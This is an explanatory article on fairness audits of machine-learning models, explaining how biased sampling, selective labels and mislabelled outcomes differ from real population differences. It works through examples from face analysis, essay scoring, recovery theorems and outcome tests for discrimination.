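# Biased sampling and real group differences in training data: why a fairness audit struggles to tell them apart

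## How a dataset comes to misrepresent a group

Banks, courts and hospitals use statistical predictions to help make many decisions, such as predictions of whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease. The predictions come from a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new people. Each record contains a person's *features* (such as age, blood pressure, income or postcode), written X, and an *outcome*, written Y, which the model has to predict. In the simplest case the outcome is either positive or negative, where "positive" means only that the thing being predicted occurred, even if it is harmful, like a tumour. A record may also give the person's *group*, such as their sex, ethnicity or age band, written A.

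The *dataset* consists of the people whose records the developers hold. The *target population* is everyone the model will be used on. *Selection* is the process, planned or not, that decides who in the population enters the dataset. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) represents selection with a variable S that equals 1 for anyone in the dataset. Developers fit and test a model on P(X, Y, A | S = 1), the distribution among selected people, but its users will apply it to people drawn from P(X, Y, A), the distribution in the whole population.

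Whether a model looks fair can depend on the choice of target population. An employer could check a hiring model on its own applicants or on everyone who applies for similar jobs. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises this question because a firm with a history of discrimination may already have changed who applies to it, and can then look fair relative to the applicants who remain. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* about models that predict whether an arrested person will reoffend. The people these models assess are there because a police officer decided to arrest them.

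### Routes into the dataset

A group is *under-represented* when its share of the dataset is smaller than its share of the target population. The recorded members of such a group may or may not resemble the missing ones, and most of what follows depends on whether they do.

Suppose a health survey posts its questionnaire to one household in ten, but to only one in fifty among speakers of a minority language, because translation is expensive. It picks households at random in both groups, and everyone answers. The survey has few minority-language speakers, but those it has are a random sample of their group. This is *uniform under-sampling*. Researchers often create this condition on purpose. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) keep only a chosen fraction of the disadvantaged group's training records and leave the test records unchanged.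 If a group supplies 20% of the records and the experimenter deletes half of them at random, its share falls to about 11%, while the proportion of positives within the group stays the same, apart from chance variation.

*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) formally defines a *group distribution shift* by comparing D, the distribution the training data should come from, with D′, the distribution it does come from. D′ is group-shifted from D if the groups' shares of the data, P(A), differ but the distribution of features and outcomes within each group, P(X, Y | A), is the same. D can be the real population or an ideal, such as a dataset with equal numbers from each group. The paper's example is a lender whose data collection overlooked poor neighbourhoods, which in the United States disproportionately means overlooking racial minorities. The example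 fits the definition only if minority residents of richer neighbourhoods are financially like those of poorer ones, which seems unlikely.

Under *selection on features*, a person's chance of entering the data depends on characteristics such as where they live, what they earn or which hospital they attend. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that poorer and older people are less likely to own a smartphone, so a dataset collected through a smartphone app is likely to underrepresent them. Medical datasets are also selected by location and wealth. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covers 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Among the studies that reported geography, 95.1% of the patient cohorts came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none from a low-income country.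 Within China and the United States, the two largest contributors, the samples came mostly from affluent regions or cities.

Selection on features changes the mix of people within a group, so the group's recorded disease rate can differ from its true rate. It does not change the disease rate among people of the same group with the same features, provided the model's inputs include the features that drove the selection. Pfohl and colleagues therefore find that the best possible model for the selected data is also the best for the population, if it is also given each person's group. A real model, however, has finite data and has to extrapolate where the selection left no records.

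*Outcome-dependent sampling* is more troublesome because, within a group, the chance of entering the dataset depends on the outcome the model is meant to predict. In *How to be fair*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible case. The tax administration used a model to pick benefit recipients for fraud checks, and the file behind the model relied heavily on tips from citizens. If Dutch citizens were more willing to report a foreign cheat than a Dutch one, which Favier and colleagues think plausible but do not claim to have shown, then fraudulent non-Dutch claimants entered the file too often and fraudulent Dutch ones too rarely.

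The arithmetic is simple if one works in odds, the number of positives per negative. For each group,

odds in the data = (chance of recording a positive ÷ chance of recording a negative) × odds in the population.

If 2% of the claimants in a group commit fraud, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98. If fraudulent claimants are three times as likely as honest ones to be included in the dataset, the odds there become 6 to 98, and the recorded fraud rate is almost 6%. When selection depends on nothing else, the odds triple at every value of the features, so a model trained on the dataset overstates the risk of everyone in the group. Selection can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) gives a toy dataset in which age and outcome are unrelated among all the people but related among those selected. *On the Societal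 Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says that such correlations look very similar to those left by a history of unequal treatment.

The remaining route is *selective labels*, where earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, no one can see whether that person would have come back to court, an example that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. A bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. Medical researchers have known the problem for decades as verification bias. Doctors establish a patient's true state only when they order the definitive test, and they don't order it for everyone. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that literature back to Begg and Greenes in 1983. In all these cases, the features may be on file for everyone, with only some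 outcomes missing. But developers typically drop the incomplete records, as Mitchell and colleagues note of bail data, so the earlier decisions determine who remains in the dataset. How badly this distorts a comparison between groups depends on how the judges, banks and doctors made those decisions.

### Differences in the population itself

A *structural group difference* is one that would still appear in a complete, error-free record of the whole target population. Calling a difference structural doesn't imply that it is fair or has a particular cause. The cause may be poverty, pollution, past discrimination, biology or several of these. Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for cases where an accurate picture of the world can still cause harm. In their example, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" could match reality and still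 reinforce a stereotype.

Such differences come in three forms. In one, the distribution of features, P(X | A), differs between groups, but the features lead to the outcome in the same way in every group. For example, if one group is older on average and disease risk rises with age identically in both, the older group will have a higher rate of the disease, and age will account for all of the excess.

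In another form, the groups differ in their *base rate*, P(Y = 1 | A), the share of a group that has the outcome. A feature difference usually produces a base-rate difference, but base rates can also differ on their own. For example, bad housing may make a lung disease more common in one group, even though the disease looks the same in every patient. Differences in recorded base rates are common in the standard test datasets. Ceccon and colleagues' examples include an income dataset in which 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, and a German credit dataset in which 73% of people over 25 but 58% of younger people count as good risks. These rates describe the people in each dataset, and one has to know how those people came to be included before treating the rates as facts about a population.

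In the last form, the relation between features and outcome, P(Y | X), differs between groups. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, give the example of a questionnaire that asks patients whether they have a "red rash". The answer helps to predict a skin condition only for certain skin colours, because the same condition looks different on dark skin. Adding more dark-skinned patients to the dataset would not make the question informative about them.

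The forms overlap. If a disease is twice as common in one group, patients in that group who have a cough are more likely to have the disease, so a difference in base rates alone changes what a doctor can infer from a symptom. The form of a difference also doesn't reveal its cause. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes doctors in different places referring patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease. The scans then differ by place because of referral policy, even if the disease runs the same course everywhere.

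### Wrong labels

With *label bias*, the right people are in the dataset and their features are correct, but the recorded outcome is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. The best-known case is an American healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and its developers used the cost of care to measure need. The health system really did spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm inferred a difference in need that did not exist and rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

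Label bias also changes a group's base rate differently from selection. If a clinic misses a quarter of the true cases in a group and records no false ones, a base rate of 20% appears as 15%. Favier and colleagues show that when such errors depend only on the true outcome and the group, the recorded rate is a linear function of the true rate, whereas outcome-dependent sampling multiplies the odds.

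### What a fairness audit computes

A *fairness audit* compares a model's predictions and errors across groups in a dataset. In an example with invented counts, a model flags patients who probably have a certain disease, and an auditor knows whether each of 1,200 patients has it.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 160 | 12 |
| Ill but not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 8 |
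| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 80 | 18 |
| Healthy and not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 162 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 200 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of ill people whom the model flags, which is 80% in the majority (160 of 200) and 60% in the minority (12 of 20). The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom it flags, which is 10% in both groups (80 of 800 and 18 of 180). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are ill, which is 67% in the majority (160 of 240) and 40% in the minority (12 of 30). The *rate of positive predictions* is the share of all people whom the model flags, whether or not they are ill, which is 24% in the majority and 15% in the minority.

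Each of these quantities has a fairness criterion that requires it to be equal across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, and this model fails it by 20 points. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions. For models that give a probability instead of a yes or no, auditors also check *calibration*. For example, in every group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% should have the outcome.

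The criteria can conflict. If the model caught 80% of ill minority patients too, it would flag 16 ill and 18 healthy people. The positive predictive value would still be only 47%, because the disease is rarer in the minority (10% against 20%) and false alarms therefore make up more of the flags. A public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, involved the same conflict. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica objected that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely to have a high-risk label. The developer answered that the positive predictive values were about equal, and both claims were accurate.

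An auditor also has to ask how much of a gap is due to the amount and composition of the training data. *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues, 2025) separates two effects. *Sample size bias* is the gap after training on a limited number of records minus the gap with unlimited records, with the groups in their true proportions in both cases. *Underrepresentation bias* is the gap at the dataset's group ratio minus the gap at the population's ratio, with the total number of records held fixed. If a minority is a tenth of the population, a dataset of 500 people that includes 50 from the minority has the right ratio and can have only sample size bias. If the dataset has 5,000 people but still only 50 from the minority, it can have underrepresentation bias as well. Neither effect includes the gap that would remain with unlimited records in the right proportions.

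The usual audit tests a model on records set aside from its training dataset, so any fault in how the records were selected affects the test as much as the training. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017), in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, warn that such a test will not reveal an unrepresentative sample. This makes it hard to tell whether a gap between groups comes from selection or from the population. In the table, the minority may have the disease half as often as the majority. Or it may have the disease just as often, at 20%, but its ill members may reach the clinic at four-ninths the rate of its healthy ones, which would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 9 and produce the same 10%. The missed cases could likewise mean that the disease shows itself differently in minority patients, or that the model had too few of them to learn from.

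## The case that the gap comes from data collection

A model may do worse on a group because its developers collected data on too few of the group's members, or on an unrepresentative selection of them. The groups themselves may be equally healthy, creditworthy or law-abiding. If this explanation is right, developers can fix the gap by gathering better data or correcting for the missing people during training. Much of the argument depends on what a training program does when most of the records come from one group.

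### Why average error favours the larger group

Most models are trained by *empirical risk minimisation*, which searches for the settings that minimise the average error over the training records. Every record counts equally, so a group that supplies 10% of the records has 10% of the weight in that average.

Take the simplest possible model, which has to give a single number c as its prediction for everybody. The true value is 10 for everyone in group A and 20 for everyone in group B, and the program measures error as the squared difference between prediction and truth. If 90% of the records come from A, the average error is

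0.9 × (c − 10)² + 0.1 × (c − 20)².

The average squared error is smallest when the prediction c equals the average of the true values, which is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. The squared error is then 1 for each member of A and 81 for each member of B. With equal numbers from the two groups, the best prediction is 15 and the squared error is 25 for everyone. Ten times as many records in the same 90/10 mix would not help B, because the average would still be 11.

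The equal mix raises the average error if the population really is 90% A. Across that population, a prediction of 11 has an average squared error of 9, and a prediction of 15 has one of 25. A developer who looks only at average error will prefer the model that predicts 11, even though it fails group B.

More generally, if B supplies a share s of the records and the true values lie a distance d apart, the squared error is s²d² for A and (1 − s)²d² for B. The mix determines which group has the larger error, but the errors arise only because the groups differ and the model has to make the same prediction for both. If the model had each person's group as an input, it could predict 10 for A and 20 for B whatever the mix.

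This limits what uneven numbers can explain on their own. Suppose age and blood pressure determine the risk of a stroke by the same formula in both groups. What a model learns from A then also applies to B, and with a large sample the 90/10 mix leaves no such gap, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the formula. A straight line fitted to a curved relation fits best at the ages with the most records, so its predictions could still be worse for B if B is mostly older people. Apart from such cases, uniform under-sampling does lasting harm mainly where the groups already differ or where the smaller group's sample is too small to learn from.

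### A scaling law for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the size and make-up of the training data:

error for the group ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The other letters are constants, which researchers estimate by training models on datasets of many sizes. The first term shrinks as the group's own sample grows, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new records come from. The last term, δ, is a floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower. A group might have a high floor because the recorded features are poor predictors for its members, as with the question about a "red rash" for patients with dark skin.

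The balance between the first two terms depends on how much the groups have in common. If developers train a separate model for each group, records from other groups cannot help and τ is zero. If group makes no difference to the prediction, and the model reflects this, σ is zero and a record from anyone is as useful as a record from the group. In an intermediate case, the features have the same effects in both groups but one group has a higher baseline. Everyone's records then help to estimate the effects, but only the group's own records help to estimate its baseline. For a simple linear model, Rolf and colleagues calculate that estimating the baseline adds 1/n_g of the unavoidable error, which is 2% for a group with 50 records and 0.02% for a group with 5,000.

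For a developer who can collect only a fixed number of records, the formula also implies that average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. If σ is the same for every group and p is 1, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares. A minority of 10% should then supply 25% of the records, because an extra record reduces error more in a small sample than in a large one. So even a developer with no interest in fairness may have a reason to over-sample minorities. This result differs from the example with 10 and 20, where average error was lowest when the records matched the population's mix, because the formula assumes that records from one group never make predictions worse for another.

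Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. For images of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own number of images. For book reviews, online courses and incomes, the total number of records had more effect. The estimated exponent p for women in the income data was only 0.018, so doubling the number of women would reduce the first term by about 1%. These estimates are rough because quite different constants can fit the same results, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into any single one. A test on skin lesion images also contradicted the assumption that extra data never hurts. The largest source, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, contained only benign lesions. Leaving it out made the model slightly better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in images from the other sources.

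### Faces and test answers

The best-known evidence for the collection view comes from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems on the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries to balance the numbers of women and men and of people with lighter and darker skin. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

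Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one face-analysis benchmark then in use and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. They explain that the makers of most large face datasets found their pictures with a face-detection program, so any kind of face the program tended to miss would be scarce in the dataset too. A high score on one of these benchmarks could hide a high error rate among the people it underrepresented.

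Buolamwini and Gebru did not have access to the companies' training data, so they could not establish that missing faces had caused the errors. They mention another possible cause, default camera settings that suit lighter skin and can leave darker faces badly exposed. More photographs from the same cameras might not solve that. The companies' response is better evidence for the collection view. They gathered more data on the groups with high error rates to reduce the errors, and Rolf and colleagues note that overall accuracy often rose as well. However, gender classification is a favourable case. Women are about half of both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, so a real difference in base rates could not explain the gap.

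School tests support this case less well, since the groups' recorded scores do differ. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied the automated scoring of short written answers in California's science test for eighth-graders. Human markers had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but on the median question only 3.76% of their answers earned the top mark, so top-scoring answers from learners made up less than 1% of all answers. Errors on so few answers add little to a model's average error, so training to minimise that average does little to correct them. The model can learn to treat the phrasing of fluent speakers as a sign of knowledge, and then mark down a learner who knows the science but words it differently.

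Wang and colleagues tested this on five questions with about 200,000 answers each. They trained a scoring model on 1% of the training answers, to imitate the small samples typical in practice, and kept a large test set. They then compared the gap between fluent speakers and learners in the share of top marks under the human markers' scores with the same gap under the model's scores. The model's gap was wider on all five questions, by 3.4% to 9.0% of the human gap. The model can widen the gap by giving undeserved top marks more often to fluent speakers than to learners, or by withholding deserved ones more often from learners.

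The result supports the averaging mechanism, but more than nine-tenths of the gap in the model's scores was already present in the human scores. The experiment used the human scores as the correct ones, so it cannot show whether they reflect the learners' knowledge of science, their schooling or the markers' reaction to imperfect English.

In an earlier study of the same test with larger samples, *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on equally large sets of answers from learners only, from fluent speakers only, and from two mixtures of both. On questions with about 30,000 answers from learners, none of the models changed the average gap by a statistically significant amount. Even the model trained only on fluent speakers' answers gave a median gap of 0.549 points, compared with 0.539 from the human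 markers. One would expect this result if good and bad answers differ in much the same way in both groups.

On questions with only about 200 answers from learners, Guo and colleagues found that a model trained on the natural mixture did not significantly widen the gap, which seems to conflict with the later result. But their test sets for these questions were also small. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary split of such a question leaves about three top-scoring learners, or fewer, to test on. With so few, a widening of around one percentage point would be very hard to detect. Both studies used BERT, a language model from 2018. The evidence on language bias is less settled for scoring by today's large language models, according to *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026), a study of physics answers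 whose title states its main finding.

### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

If the gap comes from data collection, outcome-dependent sampling can explain it better than uneven group sizes can, because it can make recorded base rates differ between groups that are really alike. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, a training procedure can correct for this bias using only the biased data, without finding the missing people.

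Their population has a larger group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best possible classifier, a rule that uses people's features to mark them positive or negative with the fewest errors. The two groups' rules may differ, but each marks the same fraction p of its group as positive. Even the best rule for a person's group is wrong about that person with probability η (the *noise*), which is below one half and the same for everyone. Both groups therefore have the same base rate, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η.

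Some records then drop out of the data. Everyone in A and every negative member of B stays, but each positive member of B stays only with probability β, regardless of their features.

Suppose that η is 1/3 and that the best rule marks 300 members of B as positive. About 200 of them really are positive and 100 are not. If β is also 1/3, about 67 of the positives remain in the data alongside all 100 negatives. A program that minimises errors on these data will mark all 300 people negative. It will also mark the rest of B negative, since most of them were negative to begin with. A hiring model trained this way would reject every applicant from B, even though B has the same proportion of good applicants as A.

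Blum and Stangl's remedy is to train the model under equal opportunity. Training still minimizes errors on the biased data, but only among models whose true positive rates, measured on that data, are the same in both groups. A model that marks all of B negative has a true positive rate of zero in B. To satisfy the constraint, it would also have to mark all of A negative, which would cause a great many errors in the larger group.

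The remedy could not work if the constraint excluded the best classifier itself. It does not, because a random loss of positives leaves true positive rates unchanged. If a rule finds 80 of a group's 100 positives and half of the positives then disappear at random, the rule will find about 40 of the remaining 50, which is still 80%. In the formula for the rule's true positive rate in B,

βp(1 − η) ÷ [βp(1 − η) + β(1 − p)η],

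β appears in every term and cancels. The rate of positive predictions does change. Suppose the rule makes no errors, half of each group is positive, and half of B's positives disappear. The rule then marks one half of A's records positive but only one third of B's. A program that had to satisfy demographic parity on these data would have to reject the best classifier.

The constraint must also be strong enough to stop the program from marking everyone negative, and this depends on the noise and on the size of the groups. Blum and Stangl's condition is

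(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0.

Both halves of the expression concern the people whom the best rule marks positive. In A, true positives outnumber negatives among them by 1 − 2η per person. In B, the figure after the loss of positives is (1 − η)β − η, which is below zero whenever ordinary training fails. The method works if A's surplus is larger than B's deficit after each is weighted by its group's share of the population. In the example above, where B is a fifth of the population, the weighted terms are 0.267 and −0.022, so the program recovers the best classifier. If B were 40% of the population, the noise 0.45 and β 0.2, the terms would be 0.06 and −0.136, and the program would mark everyone in both groups negative. As long as B is less than half of the population and the noise is below 1/3, the condition holds however few positives remain.

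The theorem also covers label bias, where some of B's positives stay in the dataset but are labelled negative, and the loss of negatives as well as positives. Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with three other methods. *Equalised odds* requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. *Reweighting* gives each remaining positive in B extra weight, until positives are as common in B as in A. The table shows which methods can recover the best classifier, provided the noise and group sizes allow it.

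| Training method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Reweighting fails in the last column because the two faults can offset each other. Suppose group B has 50 positives and 150 negatives. If two thirds of the negatives are missing from the dataset and half of the positives are labeled negative, the dataset has 100 people from B, 25 of them labeled positive. This is the same rate as in the population, one quarter, so reweighting changes nothing.

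The guarantee holds only if the loss is random among B's positives. If the missing applicants mostly came from one district or had unusual careers, the true positive rate would shift. Group A's records must be sound, the model must have access to each person's group or features that reveal it, and the noise must not depend on the features. The proof also assumes unlimited data. Most importantly, the groups must have the same underlying base rate and equally predictable outcomes, an assumption that fairness researchers call "we're all equal". Blum and Stangl accept that this assumption will not hold everywhere. They defend it for cases such as certain crimes that different groups commit at similar rates, even though police arrest them at very different rates.

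### Extensions and tests

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax several of these assumptions. Their proof starts from the fact that losing or mislabelling positives at random lowers the apparent risk of everyone in group B but leaves them ranked in the same order. The bias puts the cut-off between positive and negative in the wrong place, and a fairness constraint can move it back.

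With this approach they show that the noise may vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit and the base rates remain equal. When the noise is the same for everyone, as in the original setting, they prove that the condition on noise and group size is necessary and sufficient. They can also drop the special assumptions about how outcomes arise if the model may decline to judge uncertain cases. The program then recovers the best decisions for the people the ideal model would judge, provided the ideal model has equal true positive rates among them.

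A further result applies to any type of model, but only under three conditions. The best model must satisfy equal opportunity on the true data. It must also be *robust*, meaning that it would still be the best if everyone's risk changed slightly. Finally, positives and negatives must be lost from the data at nearly the same rate. If the model is robust to changes of 5%, the chance of keeping a positive must be within 5% of the chance of keeping a negative. So the result covers a group that is almost absent from the data, but not sampling that depends strongly on the outcome. Sharma and Deshpande also show that recovery becomes impossible if the same biased selection repeats endlessly and removes some of the group's negatives each time.

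In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much data the original theorem needs in practice. They generated artificial data that met its assumptions, deleted positives from the minority's training records, trained a model under equalised odds, and counted how often it agreed with the best classifier on complete test data. Averaged over all levels of deletion, the agreement was 83.7% with 300 training records, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. The model had only seven parameters. With 3,000 records, ordinary training did better than the constrained method when no more than 20% of the minority's positives were missing. The noise in these simulations was high (0.4), so fewer records would probably be enough with cleaner data.

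The same simulations illustrate the harm from small samples. Akpinar and colleagues deleted 99% of the minority at random, regardless of outcome, which left about 60 minority members in the training data. The resulting model agreed with the best classifier on only 69.4% of minority test cases.

Akpinar and colleagues also report that the method fails when the labels are noisier in one group than in the other. But they used equalised odds, which Blum and Stangl had shown to fail under label bias, and they flipped labels in both directions in some simulations. Their result is therefore not evidence against Blum and Stangl's theorem.

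Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, applied the same kinds of damage to real data about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. For each dataset they created 100 combinations of missing positives and missing negatives, plus ten levels of mislabelling, and left the test records unchanged. Many standard methods for training fair models became both less accurate and less fair as the damage increased. Reweighting held up well, as did one of the methods that train under a fairness constraint. Ordinary logistic regression, with no fairness correction, was also fairly stable and often fairer than the methods designed for fairness. This stability shows only that the added damage made little difference, which is a weaker result than recovery. The original datasets also served as the truth in the experiment, although they may have selection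 faults of their own.

Recovery fails most clearly when groups have different base rates. With noise of 0.2, a best classifier that marks half of its group positive has a true positive rate of 80%. One that marks a fifth of its group positive has a rate of only 50%, because a larger share of that group's positives can't be identified from the features. Equal opportunity therefore excludes the best pair of classifiers even when the dataset is complete and correct. Akpinar and colleagues simulated a case in which the best classifiers marked 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority as positive, and 40% of the minority's positives were missing from the training data. The corrected model agreed with the best classifier on 42.3% of minority cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

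## The case that the gap reflects real differences in the population

The best classifiers for two groups can have different true positive rates, as the failures of Blum and Stangl's method showed. Even if a dataset represented the population exactly, every label were correct, and the model predicted as well as the features allowed, its error rates would usually still differ between groups. Because good data would also produce a gap, an auditor can't conclude from the gap alone that the data is bad.

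### A gap without any fault in the data

Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on age. In both group A and group B, it is 10% for the young, 40% for the middle-aged and 70% for the old. Each group has 1,000 members, of whom 400 are ill. The groups differ only in their ages, with more middle-aged people in B. A model flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, which is the rule that makes the fewest errors.

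| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Young (10% risk) | 400 | 200 |
| Middle-aged (40% risk) | 200 | 600 |
| Old (70% risk, flagged) | 400 | 200 |
| Ill | 400 | 400 |
| Ill and flagged | 280 | 140 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |

The true positive rate is twice as high in group A as in group B, although the model treats people of the same age identically and the base rates are equal. Most of the ill people in B are middle-aged, and middle-aged people are more likely to be healthy than ill. No rule based on age alone can identify which of them are ill. Collecting more records would not change this, but adding the results of a blood test might, so "the best possible model" means the best one for the recorded features.

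### The best possible model under four kinds of difference

Pfohl and colleagues work out which fairness criteria the best possible model is certain to meet on representative data. They define the best model as one that gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given the model's inputs. One version uses only the features, and another also uses the person's group.

They consider two criteria. *Sufficiency* requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. A model that is calibrated within each group satisfies it. *Separation* requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. This makes the true positive rate and the false positive rate each equal across groups at every threshold.

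| Kind of difference | What differs between groups | What is the same | Guaranteed without group as an input | Guaranteed with group as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features | Outcome, given the features | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome shift | Outcome, given the features | Features | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | Base rate | Features, given the outcome | Separation | Sufficiency |
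| Presentation shift | Features, given the outcome | Base rate | Neither | Sufficiency |

The example with three ages is a *covariate shift*. Once the model has someone's age, their group adds no useful information, so both versions of the model are the same. A score of 40% means a 40% risk in either group, but the error rates differ between the groups.

In an *outcome shift*, the groups have the same features but different risks. Two groups might have the same ages and blood pressures, while damp housing makes a lung disease more common in one of them at every age. A model that isn't given group membership averages the two groups' risks, so its scores are too low for one group and too high for the other. Adding group membership corrects the scores but doesn't equalise the error rates, because more members of the high-risk group now score above any given threshold.

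A *label shift* puts the two criteria in conflict. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, and that 20% of group A but only 5% of group B are ill. Among 1,000 people from each group, the test is positive for 260 people in A, of whom 180 are ill (69%), and for 140 people in B, of whom 45 are ill (32%). The best model that doesn't use group membership gives everyone who tests positive a risk of 56%. If it flags risks above 50%, its true positive rate is 90% in both groups. A model that also uses group membership gives the correct risks of 69% and 32%, so at the same threshold it flags no one in B. Errors in B fall from 100 to 50, but the true positive rate there falls from 90% to zero. A clinic would probably choose a lower threshold, since missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm, but the same conflict would then arise with a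 rarer disease.

In a *presentation shift*, the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different, as with the "red rash" question for patients with dark skin. The best model with group as an input gives the answer to that question less weight for those patients. Their scores are then correct, but the model still finds fewer of the ill among them because its inputs carry less information about who is ill.

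The table lists only the criteria that are guaranteed to hold, though others may hold by coincidence. None of these settings guarantees equal performance on every measure, even with the best model. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 50,000 training records for each setting.

They also trained models on census survey data from California. Knowing a person's race or ethnicity helped predict enrollment in public health insurance for nearly every group, and differences in the recorded features did not generally explain the gaps in performance. The features explained more of the gaps when the models predicted whether someone's income was above $50,000. In the income data, the same score meant something different for one small group, 8,910 of about 950,000 people, than for everyone else until the researchers trained a separate model for that group. Pfohl and colleagues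 suggest that the group may have been too small a share of the data for the shared model to fit it well. Both explanations can therefore apply within one dataset.

### Infra-marginality

Economists faced the same problem when they looked for discrimination in human decisions. In 1957 Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which compares how often decisions succeed for each group. If a bank holds everyone to the same standard, Becker argued, borrowers from every group should repay equally often. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably held them to a stricter standard. In policing, the equivalent measure is how often a search finds drugs or weapons. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the outcome test as one of the most popular ways of detecting discrimination.

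Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain a flaw in the outcome test that they trace to a 2002 paper by Ian Ayres. Suppose some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while some Black drivers have a 1% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower success rate suggests discrimination against Black drivers, even though officers applied the same standard to everyone.

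Whether an officer discriminates depends on the *margin*, the level of suspicion at which the officer starts to search. The success rate of searches is an average over everyone searched, including people far above the margin, so it also depends on how risk is spread within the group. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, also affects true and false positive rates.

The test can even identify the wrong group as the one treated more harshly. In a hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For "blue" drivers, the figures are 64% and 44%. These figures could arise because officers search red drivers when they see at least a 30% chance of contraband but require a 35% chance for blue drivers, which disadvantages the red group. The same figures could also arise if officers require only a 25% chance for blue drivers,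 provided that risk varies more widely among blue drivers. In that case, officers treat the blue group more harshly.

Simoiu and colleagues address this problem by estimating the thresholds and the spread of risk together. Using data from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. Their method requires assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions and how they vary between police departments, because otherwise many combinations of thresholds and distributions would fit the data equally well.

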